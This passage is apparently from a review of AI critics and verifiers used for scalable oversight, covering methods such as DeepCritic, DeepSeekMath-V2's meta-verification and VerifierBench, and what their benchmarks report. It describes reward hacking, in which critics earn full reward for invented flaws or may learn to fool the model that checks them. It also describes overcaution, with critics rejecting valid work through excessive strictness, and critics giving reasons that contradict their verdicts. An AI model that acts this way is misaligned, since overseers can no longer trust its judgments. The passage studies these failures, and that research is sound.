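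One way to get more realistic errors is to let a model make them by accident. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked coding agents to add features to existing software and kept the cases where the new feature broke a test. Models trained on these bugs to repair software did 2% better than models trained on other bug collections, with less than half as many examples. The method could also supply a critic with realistic bugs, each confirmed by a failed test. The test doesn't explain the bug, so someone still has to write or check the explanation.

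### DeepCritic: training on the location of the error

In mathematics, developers can train a critic without asking people to rate critiques. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started from worked solutions in which people had already marked each step as right or wrong. A large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, criticised each step, then either checked the step in a different way or looked for mistakes in its first critique. Yang and colleagues kept a solution only if the second round of judgments matched the human marks on every step. They had the model merge the two rounds into one long critique.

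They trained a much smaller model on about 4,500 of these critiques, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The critic earned a reward of 1 if it correctly identified the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, and 0 otherwise.

Another version needed no human marks in this second stage. To test a step, a model completed the solution from that point many times. The procedure marked a step as the first error if every completion failed from that step onward, while more than half had succeeded from each earlier step.

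The test score combined accuracy on flawed solutions, where the critic had to find the first wrong step, with accuracy on correct ones. The small model's average score rose from 34.1 to 54.1 after training on the long critiques. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 67.1 with human marks, or to 63.5 with automatic marks. GPT-4o scored 58.2.

The critiques also helped a model ten times the critic's size correct its work. On 500 mathematics problems, the large model's accuracy rose from 77.0% to 82.0% when it revised the solutions that DeepCritic had rejected. The revisions corrected 7% of the answers and changed 2% from right to wrong. With critiques from the small model before training, accuracy fell to 76.2%. Another critic often solved the problem while criticising a solution, so the large model could copy the answer. Yang and colleagues therefore reported that critic's results separately.

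However, the reward depends only on where the critic places the error, and researchers have since tried to reward the reasons as well. An example that Yang and colleagues present as a success shows why the reasons need checking. The problem is to find the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. The solution calls the first integer x, so that 4x + 12 = y², and states that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. DeepCritic objects that y only has to be even.

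The objection is false. Let y = 2k, so that x = k² − 3. Since x is even, k must be odd, so y − 2 = 2(k − 1) and y + 2 = 2(k + 1) are both divisible by 4. Without the condition that x is even, y could be 4, which gives x = 1. DeepCritic's argument contains several lines of correct algebra, and its only mistake is to omit this condition. The paper's figure marks the step as an error, so if the training data does too, this false objection would earn the full reward.

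### Weak critics for stronger models

The critic may have to be weaker than the model it criticises, as people will be if models surpass them. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model criticise a larger model's answers and let the larger model revise them. The small model could suggest, for example, that the answer had missed a condition, without having to find the exact error.

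In one test on 60 competition problems, the small model solved 40% by itself and the larger one 71.7%. After one round of criticism and revision, the larger model solved 75%, which is two more problems than before. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, a different pair of models improved from 61.6% to 72.1%.

Jin and colleagues tested how much the quality of the critique mattered by reusing a single critique across 16 attempts at each question. They chose either a critique that had turned a wrong answer into a right one or, where one existed, a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one of the 16 final answers was right.

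| Test | No critique or revision | Harmful critique | Helpful critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 83.8% | 83.3% | 92.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.8% | 88.0% | 90.9% |

On the science questions, the gain depended on a good critique. On IFEval, even harmful critiques came with a ten-point gain, so the chance to revise may account for much of the improvement. Jin and colleagues did not test how much the model improved when it revised without a critique, although Saunders and colleagues had included that comparison.

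They also used the critiques for training. The small model criticised the larger model's answers, and the larger model revised them. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique passed a check for relevance and usefulness, which was meant to remove critiques that had merely preceded a lucky revision. They then trained the larger model, without showing it the critique, to match the word probabilities it had produced when it could see the critique.

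Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The method also requires knowing whether each revised answer is correct, which people don't know on the tasks scalable oversight is meant for.

### Critics in everyday code review

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a critic descended from this research, the code reviewer in OpenAI's coding system, Codex. In October 2025 it reviewed more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) a day from outside the company. They considered CriticGPT unsuitable for this work because it had been designed for simpler tasks. The new reviewer can read the whole codebase and run code. In their tests with GPT-5, this access helped it find more critical bugs and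 raise fewer false alarms.

Trębacz and colleagues also decided how to balance precision and recall, which McAleese and colleagues had left open. A comment is worth showing to a programmer if

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is greater than zero. Suppose a real bug would cost 60 minutes later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm costs another 15 in lost time and trust. A comment with an 80% chance of being right is worth 48 − 10 − 3 = 35 minutes. At 20% it is worth 12 − 10 − 12 = −10, so the reviewer should leave it out. The break-even point in this invented example is one chance in three.

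They therefore accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, since programmers stop using a tool that raises too many. They recommend the opposite balance for a critic that supplies rewards during training, because no person has to read its false alarms and a missed error could teach the model a bad habit. This is a reason to build two separate critics. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that false alarms can also harm training, because a model trained to satisfy an oversensitive critic may become overcautious.

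Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% for those written by people. Programmers found many comments worth acting on, but they may have changed some code to satisfy mistaken ones, and they often used Codex to make the changes.

Anthropic introduced a similar tool in 2026. According to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, several agents look for bugs in parallel, try to verify them to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. The tool commented on 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 findings. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect.

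Anthropic's figure is hard to compare with the 22% of correct hardware designs that models rejected in *RTLReviewBench*, because in the hardware test it was known which designs were correct, whereas Anthropic's figure depends on engineers noticing and marking false objections. InfoQ (2026) reports that the tool leaves people to approve changes, and that AI researcher Nir Zabari criticised the announcement for lacking technical detail.

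## Rewarding the reasons and not only the verdict

DeepCritic earned its full reward for placing an error at the right step, regardless of how it explained the error. A critic that gives a whole proof a single mark can even more easily be right by luck. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) pointed out this weakness in a critic they were training at the Chinese company DeepSeek, and they changed its reward to also depend on the reasons it gave.

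### Full marks for an invented flaw

Shao and colleagues wanted a model that could write and check proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, without software to confirm the steps. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs for them, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample. The mathematicians gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or gap.

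They then trained a critic, which they call a verifier, to describe the flaws in a proof and give it one of the same three scores. If s is the experts' score and s′ is the critic's, the critic earned

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

They multiplied this by a format reward, which was 1 if the critic followed the required layout and 0 if it did not.

The formula doesn't depend on the flaws the critic describes. Suppose the experts gave a proof 0 because it relies on a false lemma. A critic that also gives it 0 earns 1, whether it cites the lemma or invents a division by zero. A critic that notices two real but minor gaps, misses the lemma and gives the proof 0.5 earns only 0.5, less than the critic that invented a flaw.

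On a correct proof, the score reward already discourages false objections, because lowering the score moves it away from the experts' mark. The loophole exists only for flawed proofs, where a critic can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason.

### Adding a reward for the reasons

To close it, Shao and colleagues introduced meta-verification, which checks whether the flaws in a critique exist and whether they justify the score. Experts first rated a sample of the critic's analyses. An analysis got 0 if every flaw it named was unfounded and 0.5 if some were real and some were not. If all the flaws were real, it got 1, or 0.5 if its score didn't fit them or its wording was inaccurate. Shao and colleagues then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings, using the same kind of reward as for the critic. The critic's new reward was

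R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. The table applies both rewards to the proof with the false lemma, assuming that the layout is right and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| What the critic reports | Its score | Reward without meta-verification | Rating of the reasons | Reward with meta-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The false lemma | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
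| An invented division by zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two real minor gaps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No flaws | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The critic that found the minor gaps gets a reward of 0.5 either way, but only because those gaps alone would justify a score of 0.5. If it had identified the false lemma and still given a score of 0.5, the score would not have matched the flaw, and the reward would have dropped to 0.25.

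The last row looks odd because the rating rules accept any analysis that reports no flaws, even if the proof has obvious ones. Meta-verification therefore penalizes a critic for inventing errors but leaves the penalty for missing them to the score reward.

After this training, the average rating of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. But both ratings come from the meta-verifier, the model whose ratings the critic had just been trained to raise. The critic may be inventing fewer flaws, or it may be inventing flaws that the meta-verifier is worse at spotting. The accuracy of the critic's scores for the proofs is firmer evidence because experts had marked the proofs, and that accuracy stayed the same.

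### Tests with human reasons to compare

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea in *AdvancedMathBench*, using experts' verdicts. They trained one version of a critic of university-level proofs with a reward for its verdict alone and another with a reward that also covered its reasons, then tested both on 94 held-out proofs. Rewarding the reasons raised the share of invalid proofs that the critic rejected from 67.3% to 72.1%, and it accepted about as many valid ones. The verdicts improved here too, though the difference on invalid proofs comes to fewer than five proofs.

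Their meta-verifier had an easier task than DeepSeek's because it could compare each critique with an expert's account of the real errors. Given that account, it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. Kong and colleagues use the same method in VerifierBench, which measures how often other models reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons.

Rewarding only the verdict can also make the reasons worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, trained models to compare two answers to a request, list reasons and pick the better answer. People had already given reasons for the same comparisons, so the researchers could measure what share of those reasons a model also gave. The share was 25% before training and 21% after training on verdicts alone. It rose to 37% when they multiplied the verdict reward by a reward for matching the human reasons. Both versions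 received almost the same verdict reward during training, so checking only the verdicts would not have revealed the difference.

When the model was trained on verdicts alone, the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With a reward for reasons, that share fell almost to zero. An AI judge did the matching and labelling. On creative writing, where other people had supplied the reasons, the gain was much smaller, from 24% to 25%. Rewarding only the reasons also failed, because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

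In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a drawback of multiplying the rewards for critics of images. A critic that gets the verdict wrong receives no reward for its reasons, so a weak critic seldom learns which of its reasons were good. They split the training into two tasks: deciding whether an image matches its description, and marking the error in images known to be flawed. Splitting the tasks instead of multiplying the rewards raised the average score on a test of image checking from 0.661 to 0.668 for one model and from 0.671 to 0.680 for another.

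Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that it was better to withhold the reward for reasons when the verdict was wrong. Rewarding the reasons anyway lowered their critic's average accuracy from 64.8% to 62.8%. This need not conflict with the result from Zhang and colleagues, who rewarded the critic for locating errors in a separate task, whereas Wang, Wang and colleagues rewarded reasons that had just led to a wrong verdict.

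### Paying a model to admit its own errors

Shao and colleagues next used their critic to train a model that writes proofs. This model was a poor judge of its own work. When they had it write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate critic easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded it for both the proof and the assessment:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_proof + 0.24 × R_self).

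R_proof is the critic's score for the proof. R_self is the closeness of the writer's own score to the critic's, multiplied by the meta-verification rating of the writer's self-analysis.

If the proof deserves 0, the writer gets no reward for calling it perfect but 0.24 for scoring it 0 and naming the real flaw. If the proof deserves 0.5, the writer gets 0.50 for calling it perfect and 0.62 for assessing it accurately. Only a correct proof can get the full reward of 1. The writer's best strategy is therefore to find and fix its mistakes before it answers, and its next best is to admit them.

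The critic supplies every rating in this formula, so the writer counts as "honest" when its assessment of its own proof matches the critic's. If both miss the same error, the writer earns the full reward for a wrong proof.

DeepSeek's human experts judged that the finished system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and they gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The system wrote many proofs for each problem and kept revising them until one passed 64 separate checks or the system ran out of rounds. According to Shao and colleagues, it usually identified the real flaws in the proofs it couldn't complete.

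These marks measure the whole system, so they don't show how much the reward for self-analysis contributed. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team at NVIDIA largely followed DeepSeek's reward design but changed the weights from 0.76 and 0.24 to 1 and 0, which removed that reward. The team's system, which combined three models, scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 Olympiad, one above the gold-medal threshold. Strong results therefore don't require the reward for self-analysis, though it may still help.

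### Labelling proofs without experts

As the proof writer improved, its mistakes became subtler and took experts longer to find. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with a procedure that uses the critic many times:

1. The critic writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the model makes m meta-verification checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
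3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the proof gets 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose a single check accepts an invented flaw 20% of the time. If five checks make their mistakes independently, a majority will accept the flaw only about 6% of the time. But if whatever makes one check wrong makes all five wrong, voting leaves the risk at 20%. The checks come from the same model and concern the same text, so the true figure probably lies between these two.

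Voting on alleged flaws cannot catch a flaw that all n analyses miss, so the proof gets a score of 1 and the next critic learns to accept proofs like it. The procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks, but they give no figure.

### Is it easier to check a critique than to write one?

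Shao and colleagues justify this procedure by saying that reviewing a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025, revised January 2026) tested a similar idea with people, namely whether critiquing a critique is easier than writing one, and whether critiquing that second critique is easier still.

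They recruited 32 graduates and used five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Some participants answered a question and explained their reasoning. Others read two such answers, critiqued them and gave their own answer. At the next level, participants read the two answers and two critiques of them, then critiqued the critiques and gave their own answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each level. It also includes a majority vote among three critiques, which takes about as much total work as one critique of critiques.

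| Task | One answer | One critique | Vote of three critiques | One critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

Accuracy rose at every level, but much of the second rise came from the extra work. Critiquing the critiques raised accuracy by zero to four percentage points over the vote. Each question counts for 1.6 points, so even the largest gain, in mathematics, amounts to fewer than three questions.

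The researchers added a third level for two of the tasks. Accuracy reached 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, compared with 63.3% and 91.2% for the best vote that took similar effort.

The time participants took is more direct evidence of difficulty. Higher-level critiques were quicker in some subjects, even though participants had more to read. In Chinese reading, the average fell from 17.8 minutes for an answer to 13.9 for a critique and 10.3 for a critique of critiques. In mathematics, it rose slightly, from 14.6 to 15.5 minutes.

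However, participants at each level could see everything written at the levels below, and they had to answer the original question again. Someone with two answers and two critiques could choose the right option without working out whether either critique was valid. The experiment measures how much a chain of opinions helps people answer a question, but a meta-verifier has to tell real flaws from invented ones.

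### People checking a stronger model

Wen, Lou and colleagues then replaced the earlier participants with AI models. They chose harder mathematics and English questions, on which the models did better than the participants. A small and a large version of Qwen2.5 wrote the answers, critiques and critiques of critiques, and people judged the output at each level. The table gives the percentage of questions that people answered correctly.

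| Task and model | Without AI | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, small model | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, large model | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, small model | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, large model | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

In ten of the twelve comparisons, people were more accurate than the AI output they were judging, by up to 8.6 points. This is encouraging because they were weaker than the model when they worked alone. But most of their improvement came from simply seeing the model's answers. Across the four rows, people gave six more correct answers out of 256 when critiques were added. Adding critiques of critiques then reduced the total by one, and people did worse in three of the four rows.

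Before the experiment, the researchers removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. People most need help with the ones it always got wrong, because every answer they see to those questions is wrong.

Models judging other models did badly when both answers they critiqued were wrong. Gemma 2 9B found the right answer 13.6% of the time and Qwen2.5 14B 1.1% of the time. At the third level, the figures for two wrong inputs were 2.7% and 1.3%. Both are small models from 2024, and current ones would surely do better, but for these models the extra levels did not solve the problem of mistakes that both inputs shared.

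A small test by Wang, Wang and colleagues is closer to what a meta-verifier does. They had models decide whether each of 49 critiques was sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time, GPT-5 mini 49% and GPT-4o mini 27%. When a model instead measured how closely the main points of each critique matched those of a human critique, the figures rose to 92%, 86% and 73%. The task was harder than finding a false step in a proof, because the critiques compared answers to everyday requests, and a true but trivial complaint could count as unsound. Still, the test shows that a critique isn't necessarily easy to check just because someone else has already written it.

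### Who checks the checker?

If a critic needs a meta-verifier because its reasons may be false, the meta-verifier seems to need a checker too, as does that checker, and so on. Wen, Lou and colleagues reply that each check is easier than the one before, much as a manager can assess a subordinate's report without redoing the work behind it. If they are right, the chain can stop at a question simple enough for a person to answer reliably.

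Their own results modestly support this reply for one extra level, but are mixed beyond that. Easier steps also aren't enough if the last step in the chain is still unreliable.

DeepSeek's chain ended in experts' ratings of the critic's analyses. Such ratings can go out of date, because a critic in training starts to write critiques unlike the ones people rated. Wang, Wang and colleagues observed this with a model they trained to predict critique quality. Its accuracy fell as the critic changed, but stayed high if they kept retraining it on the critic's latest output. They needed no new human critiques for this, because they could compare each new model critique with the existing human one for the same question.

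Zhang and colleagues ended the chain in a rule. Their critic draws a box around the error in an image, and a formula compares this box with the correct one:

reward = area where the boxes overlap ÷ total area they cover.

No model judges the critic's reasons, so the critic has no judge to fool. Critics trained this way did about as well as critics that explained the error in words to an AI judge. Their average scores were 0.661 against 0.662 for one model and 0.671 against 0.670 for the other. But someone has to supply the correct boxes, and the formula, like DeepCritic's reward, checks only the location of the error.

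Adding levels of meta-verification also does little to catch errors that the critic never mentions, because each level checks only the claims made at the level below. NVIDIA's results at the 2026 Olympiad illustrate the risk. The system's own critics estimated its total at about 32 points, as did a separate jury of AI models that graded the proofs afterwards, but the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from the two problems the system had failed to solve, which the graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the overestimate to a blind spot that the critics and the jury shared.

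## Testing whether the reasons are right when the verdict is right

DeepSeek measured its critic's reasons with the same meta-verifier that had rewarded them. An independent test needs answers whose errors experts have already located, mixed with answers that are correct. The critic writes a critique of each answer without seeing the experts' notes, and the testers then score three things separately:

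- *Verdict*: does the critic correctly judge whether the answer is right or wrong?
- *Location*: does it point to the place where the answer fails?
- *Reason*: does it correctly explain why the answer fails there?

### A proof with two errors

An example from VerifierBench, the test of critics in AdvancedMathBench, shows how these scores can differ. A proof is meant to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves around a given area. It shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle, and in step 9 it concludes that the circle is the shortest. But it never shows that a shortest curve exists. The same kind of argument would prove that 1 is the largest whole number, since any number above 1 is smaller than its square and so can't be the largest.

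The experts marked step 9 as a fatal error. They also marked a small slip in step 5, where the proof defines a vector pointing to the right of the curve but uses the sign convention for one pointing left. The table shows how some possible critiques would score.

| What the critic objects to | Verdict | Location of the fatal error | Reason the proof fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missing existence proof in step 9 and the sign slip in step 5 | Right | Right | Right |
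| Only the missing existence proof in step 9 | Right | Right | Right |
| Only the sign slip in step 5 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| An invented mistake in step 9's formula for the perimeter of a circle | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Nothing | Wrong | None given | None given |

The sign slip is real, but fixing it would not make the proof valid. If only the first error counted in the test, the critic would get credit for finding the slip, whether or not it found the fatal error. Kong and colleagues therefore had their experts read past minor errors until they found one that invalidated the proof.

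Other researchers create the known errors themselves. *DATUM* (2026), which concerns reasoning about space, planted a false statement in each of 283 correct pieces of reasoning to see whether critics could find it. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) also used planted errors, to test a judge of reasoning about software vulnerabilities.

### Why the test needs correct answers

In *RTLReviewBench*, the test of hardware reviewers, GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the buggy designs but rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% of the buggy designs and rejected 1.8% of the correct ones. A test with only buggy designs would have ranked GPT-4.1 higher.

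Critics can also object too rarely. *RPCBench* (2026) gave 11 models 400 requests for recommendations, each in a sound version and a version with a faulty premise. The models wrongly objected to the sound version in 24 of 4,400 responses, but found the fault in only 2,176 of 4,400 responses to the faulty version. Since the two versions differed only in the fault, the researchers also counted the pairs in which a model objected only to the faulty version. A critic that objected to everything would score zero on this measure, and the models scored 49%.

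An answer that looks correct may contain errors nobody has recorded. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in copies of real scientific papers and kept an unaltered copy of each. The original papers might already have contained errors, so the researchers had to assess the objections to the unaltered copies instead of counting them all as false.

Incomplete notes cause a similar problem. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that lists the limitations of scientific papers. Its developers examined 100 items from the system that matched nothing in the annotators' notes. They classed 40 as real limitations that the annotators had described in less detail, and 27 as plausible ones that the annotators had not recorded. They classed only 13 as incorrect. The developers were judging their own system, but the result suggests that counting every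 unmatched objection as false can greatly overstate a critic's errors.

Asking raters whether a critique convinces them doesn't show whether its reasons are right, since false objections can persuade too. Even well-informed raters can be biased. For *RTLReviewBench*, two AI judges assessed the critics' explanations with access to the correct design and the output of the failed simulation. Each still favoured explanations from its own developer's models, in one case by 9 percentage points. To measure validity, testers have to compare a critique with an independently established error, for instance one shown by a failed test.

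### VerifierBench

VerifierBench contains 888 proofs that models wrote for university-level and doctoral-exam problems. Kong and colleagues favoured proofs that received conflicting verdicts when one model checked them repeatedly, so the test concentrates on proofs that are hard to judge. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics decided whether each proof was valid, and located and explained any errors.

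The first set of scores covers only the verdict. For the second, another model compares the critique with the experts' notes and gives one of four marks:

- 1 for a correct verdict that a proof is valid, or for finding all the relevant errors in an invalid proof without significant false objections;
- 0.75 for finding the fatal error but missing smaller errors or adding minor false objections;
- 0.5 for rejecting an invalid proof for weak or mistaken reasons;
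- 0 for a wrong verdict.

For the proof about the circle, the critique that names both errors would get 1, and the one that names only the missing existence proof would get 0.75. A critique that objects only to the sign slip, or invents a mistake in the perimeter formula, would still get 0.5.

The table shows the results for seven of the eleven models and settings that Kong and colleagues tested. The last column gives the average mark for a correct rejection, which is the credit for invalid proofs divided by the share rejected.

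| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Credit on invalid proofs, with reasons | Average mark per correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 0.79 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 0.80 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 0.83 |
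| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 0.92 |
| Average of all eleven | 85.3% | 57.5% | 45.2% | 0.79 |

GPT-5.5-xhigh, which is GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but received only 55.1% of the available credit on them, an average mark of about 0.75 per correct rejection. That average could mean that every correct rejection identified the main error but was incomplete, or that half were perfect and half rested on weak or mistaken reasons. Given the published averages, the share of correct rejections with poor reasons could be anywhere from none to about half.

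On average, including the reasons lowered the score on invalid proofs by 12.3 points and the overall score, which combines performance on valid and invalid proofs, by 9.0 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best overall score with reasons, 65.1 out of 100.

The marking is lenient because a critic gets half credit for an invented error if the proof happens to be invalid. It is also strict, because a proof with only a small, repairable slip counts as invalid, so a critic that reasonably overlooks the slip gets no credit.

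Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and gpt-oss-120b each accepted at least 94% of the valid proofs but rejected fewer than half of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the fewest invalid proofs, but its correct rejections had the highest average mark, and at most about 15% of them can have rested on poor reasons. It may have objected only to errors it could identify clearly. If so, its critiques would be trustworthy, but its acceptance of a proof would be little evidence that the proof is valid.

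GPT-5.5-xhigh had the opposite problem. It rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a serious gap. A checker may confirm that the omission is there but still has to decide whether it matters. The model also accepted 112 invalid proofs. About two thirds of these had reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps, and another fifth had structural errors, such as incomplete arguments.

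gpt-oss-120b, one of the weaker critics in the table, graded the reasons given in the critiques. It could still do this reliably because it had the experts' notes, which a checker in ordinary use would not have.

### FindTheFlaws

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, tested critics in a wider range of subjects. They assembled five datasets of correct and flawed answers:

- *Adversarial MedQA* has model-written answers to medical exam questions that the researchers chose to be difficult for models.
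- *GPQA Diamond Plus* has graduate-level science questions, with flawed solutions that experts wrote.
- *Modified TheoremQA* has correct and flawed model-written solutions to problems that require theorems.
- *Python650* has programs and model-written arguments about whether the programs are correct.
- *CELS* has model-written answers about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language based on formal logic. Experts marked each sentence.

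The researchers tested eight models from 2024 and 2025. The verdict score in the table is an F1 score, and the next column gives the share of flawed items for which the critic named the same error as an expert. Each of these figures comes from the best model on that task. The last column shows how well human experts named errors, where the researchers measured this.

| Dataset | Verdict score | Error named by best model | Error named by people |
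|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 0.80 | 69% | Not measured |
| Modified TheoremQA | 0.87 | 87% | Not measured |
| Python650, arguments about programs | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| CELS, law | 0.90 | 82% | 59% |
| CELS, Lojban | 0.90 | 87% | 87% |
| CELS, surgery | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

The two kinds of score use different scales, so subtracting one from the other would not give the share of bad reasons. Comparing models is more informative. On the science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but GPT-4o was worse at naming the error, which the verdict scores alone would not show.

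Some of the human figures may reflect disagreement more than inability. The medical result comes from one clinician, whereas several helped establish the reference answers. For the science questions, Recchia and colleagues gave o3 the correct and flawed solutions together and asked it to identify the first error. It named the same error as the solution's author 79% of the time. Without the correct solution, the best critic did so 69% of the time. Critics therefore missed some errors that a model could find by comparing the two solutions, but some of the remaining failures may be disputes over which error came first.

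One part of the Python650 test covers reasons alone, using 294 arguments that reach the right verdict about a program but misidentify what is wrong with it or otherwise reason badly. The best model correctly identified the flaw in 40% of these arguments, and human experts did so in 26%. The researchers found that models and people often missed subtle mistakes in an argument whose conclusion was right. Agreement among experts was also poor on this task, so its labels are less certain than the test's other labels. Even so, the result is a warning for anyone who relies on a checker to filter out bad reasons, because a true conclusion may make a false objection harder to notice.

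### Short designs, long papers and open problems

Results from later in 2026 are better for some tasks. *RTLReviewBench* audited the models' reasons in all 1,309 cases where a model correctly flagged a buggy hardware design. The model had named the real defect in 94% of them, and the strongest models nearly always did. The designs were short, between 6 and 134 lines.

Weaker models did worse. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the bug in only 41%. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a design with a faulty reset, but neither mentioned the reset, and both blamed syntax that the language allows.

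The same experiments show that a critic's stated reason may have little to do with its verdict. The usual prompt put the verdict before the reason, and in 15 responses the explanation contradicted the verdict. For example, Gemma 4 labeled a circuit correct and then wrote that it computed the wrong logical function. When the models had to give the reason first, they got all 15 cases right.

For three weaker models, moving the analysis before the verdict was alone enough to raise accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. Asking for a step-by-step analysis after the verdict lowered accuracy by about one point. Accuracy changed little for models that already reasoned at length before answering. At least for models that don't reason beforehand, testers should ask for the reason first, because an explanation that comes after the verdict can't have informed it.

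Long documents are still harder to check. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, and counted an error as detected only if the model's review identified it. The errors ranged from wrong signs in equations to citations that reversed a source's conclusion. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Claude Opus 4.7 found 53% and 72%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 37% and 51%.

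For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to the unaltered papers were clearly false. But across the leading systems, 30% of mathematical objections to the astrophysics papers and 67% of those to the machine-learning papers were judged false, compared with 3% of general objections. The researchers checked the mathematical objections with a module from Skepthical, their own reviewing system, which was also one of the systems compared. Mistakes in that module could therefore distort these rates and the ranking. Even with a high rate of false objections, a critic may still be useful in mathematics, because a checker can often settle an objection by calculation.

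*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested 20 leading models on proofs with planted errors and expert grades, and found that the models still fell short of expert-level agreement.

Open research problems test whether critics can handle errors that nobody planted. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system that uses a critic while trying to solve such problems. The critic helped filter out wrong solutions on almost all the problems. However, it accepted one proof that human referees rejected for relying on an unproved technical claim, and it repeatedly rejected another that referees considered correct apart from minor revisions.

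The researchers later gave the wrongly accepted proof to GPT-5.5 Pro. The model partly identified the weak point but underestimated how serious it was, so it wrongly rated the proof as needing only minor revisions. On another problem, a critic with memory of earlier drafts accepted seven incomplete versions, and a fresh critic rejected all seven.

### What a checker gains from a critic

The number of errors people avoid by using a critic depends on the critic's scores, how common errors are, and how well the checker distinguishes valid critiques from false objections.

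Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong. The critic raises a valid critique of 60% of the wrong answers and a false objection to another 20%. It also raises a false objection to 30% of the right answers. This gives:

- 12 valid critiques of wrong answers;
- 4 false objections to wrong answers;
- 24 false objections to right answers.

Of the critic's 40 objections, 16 concern wrong answers. Knowing only that the critic objected therefore raises the chance that an answer is wrong from 20% to 40%. The critic objects to 80% of the wrong answers, but it gives a valid reason for only 60% of all wrong answers.

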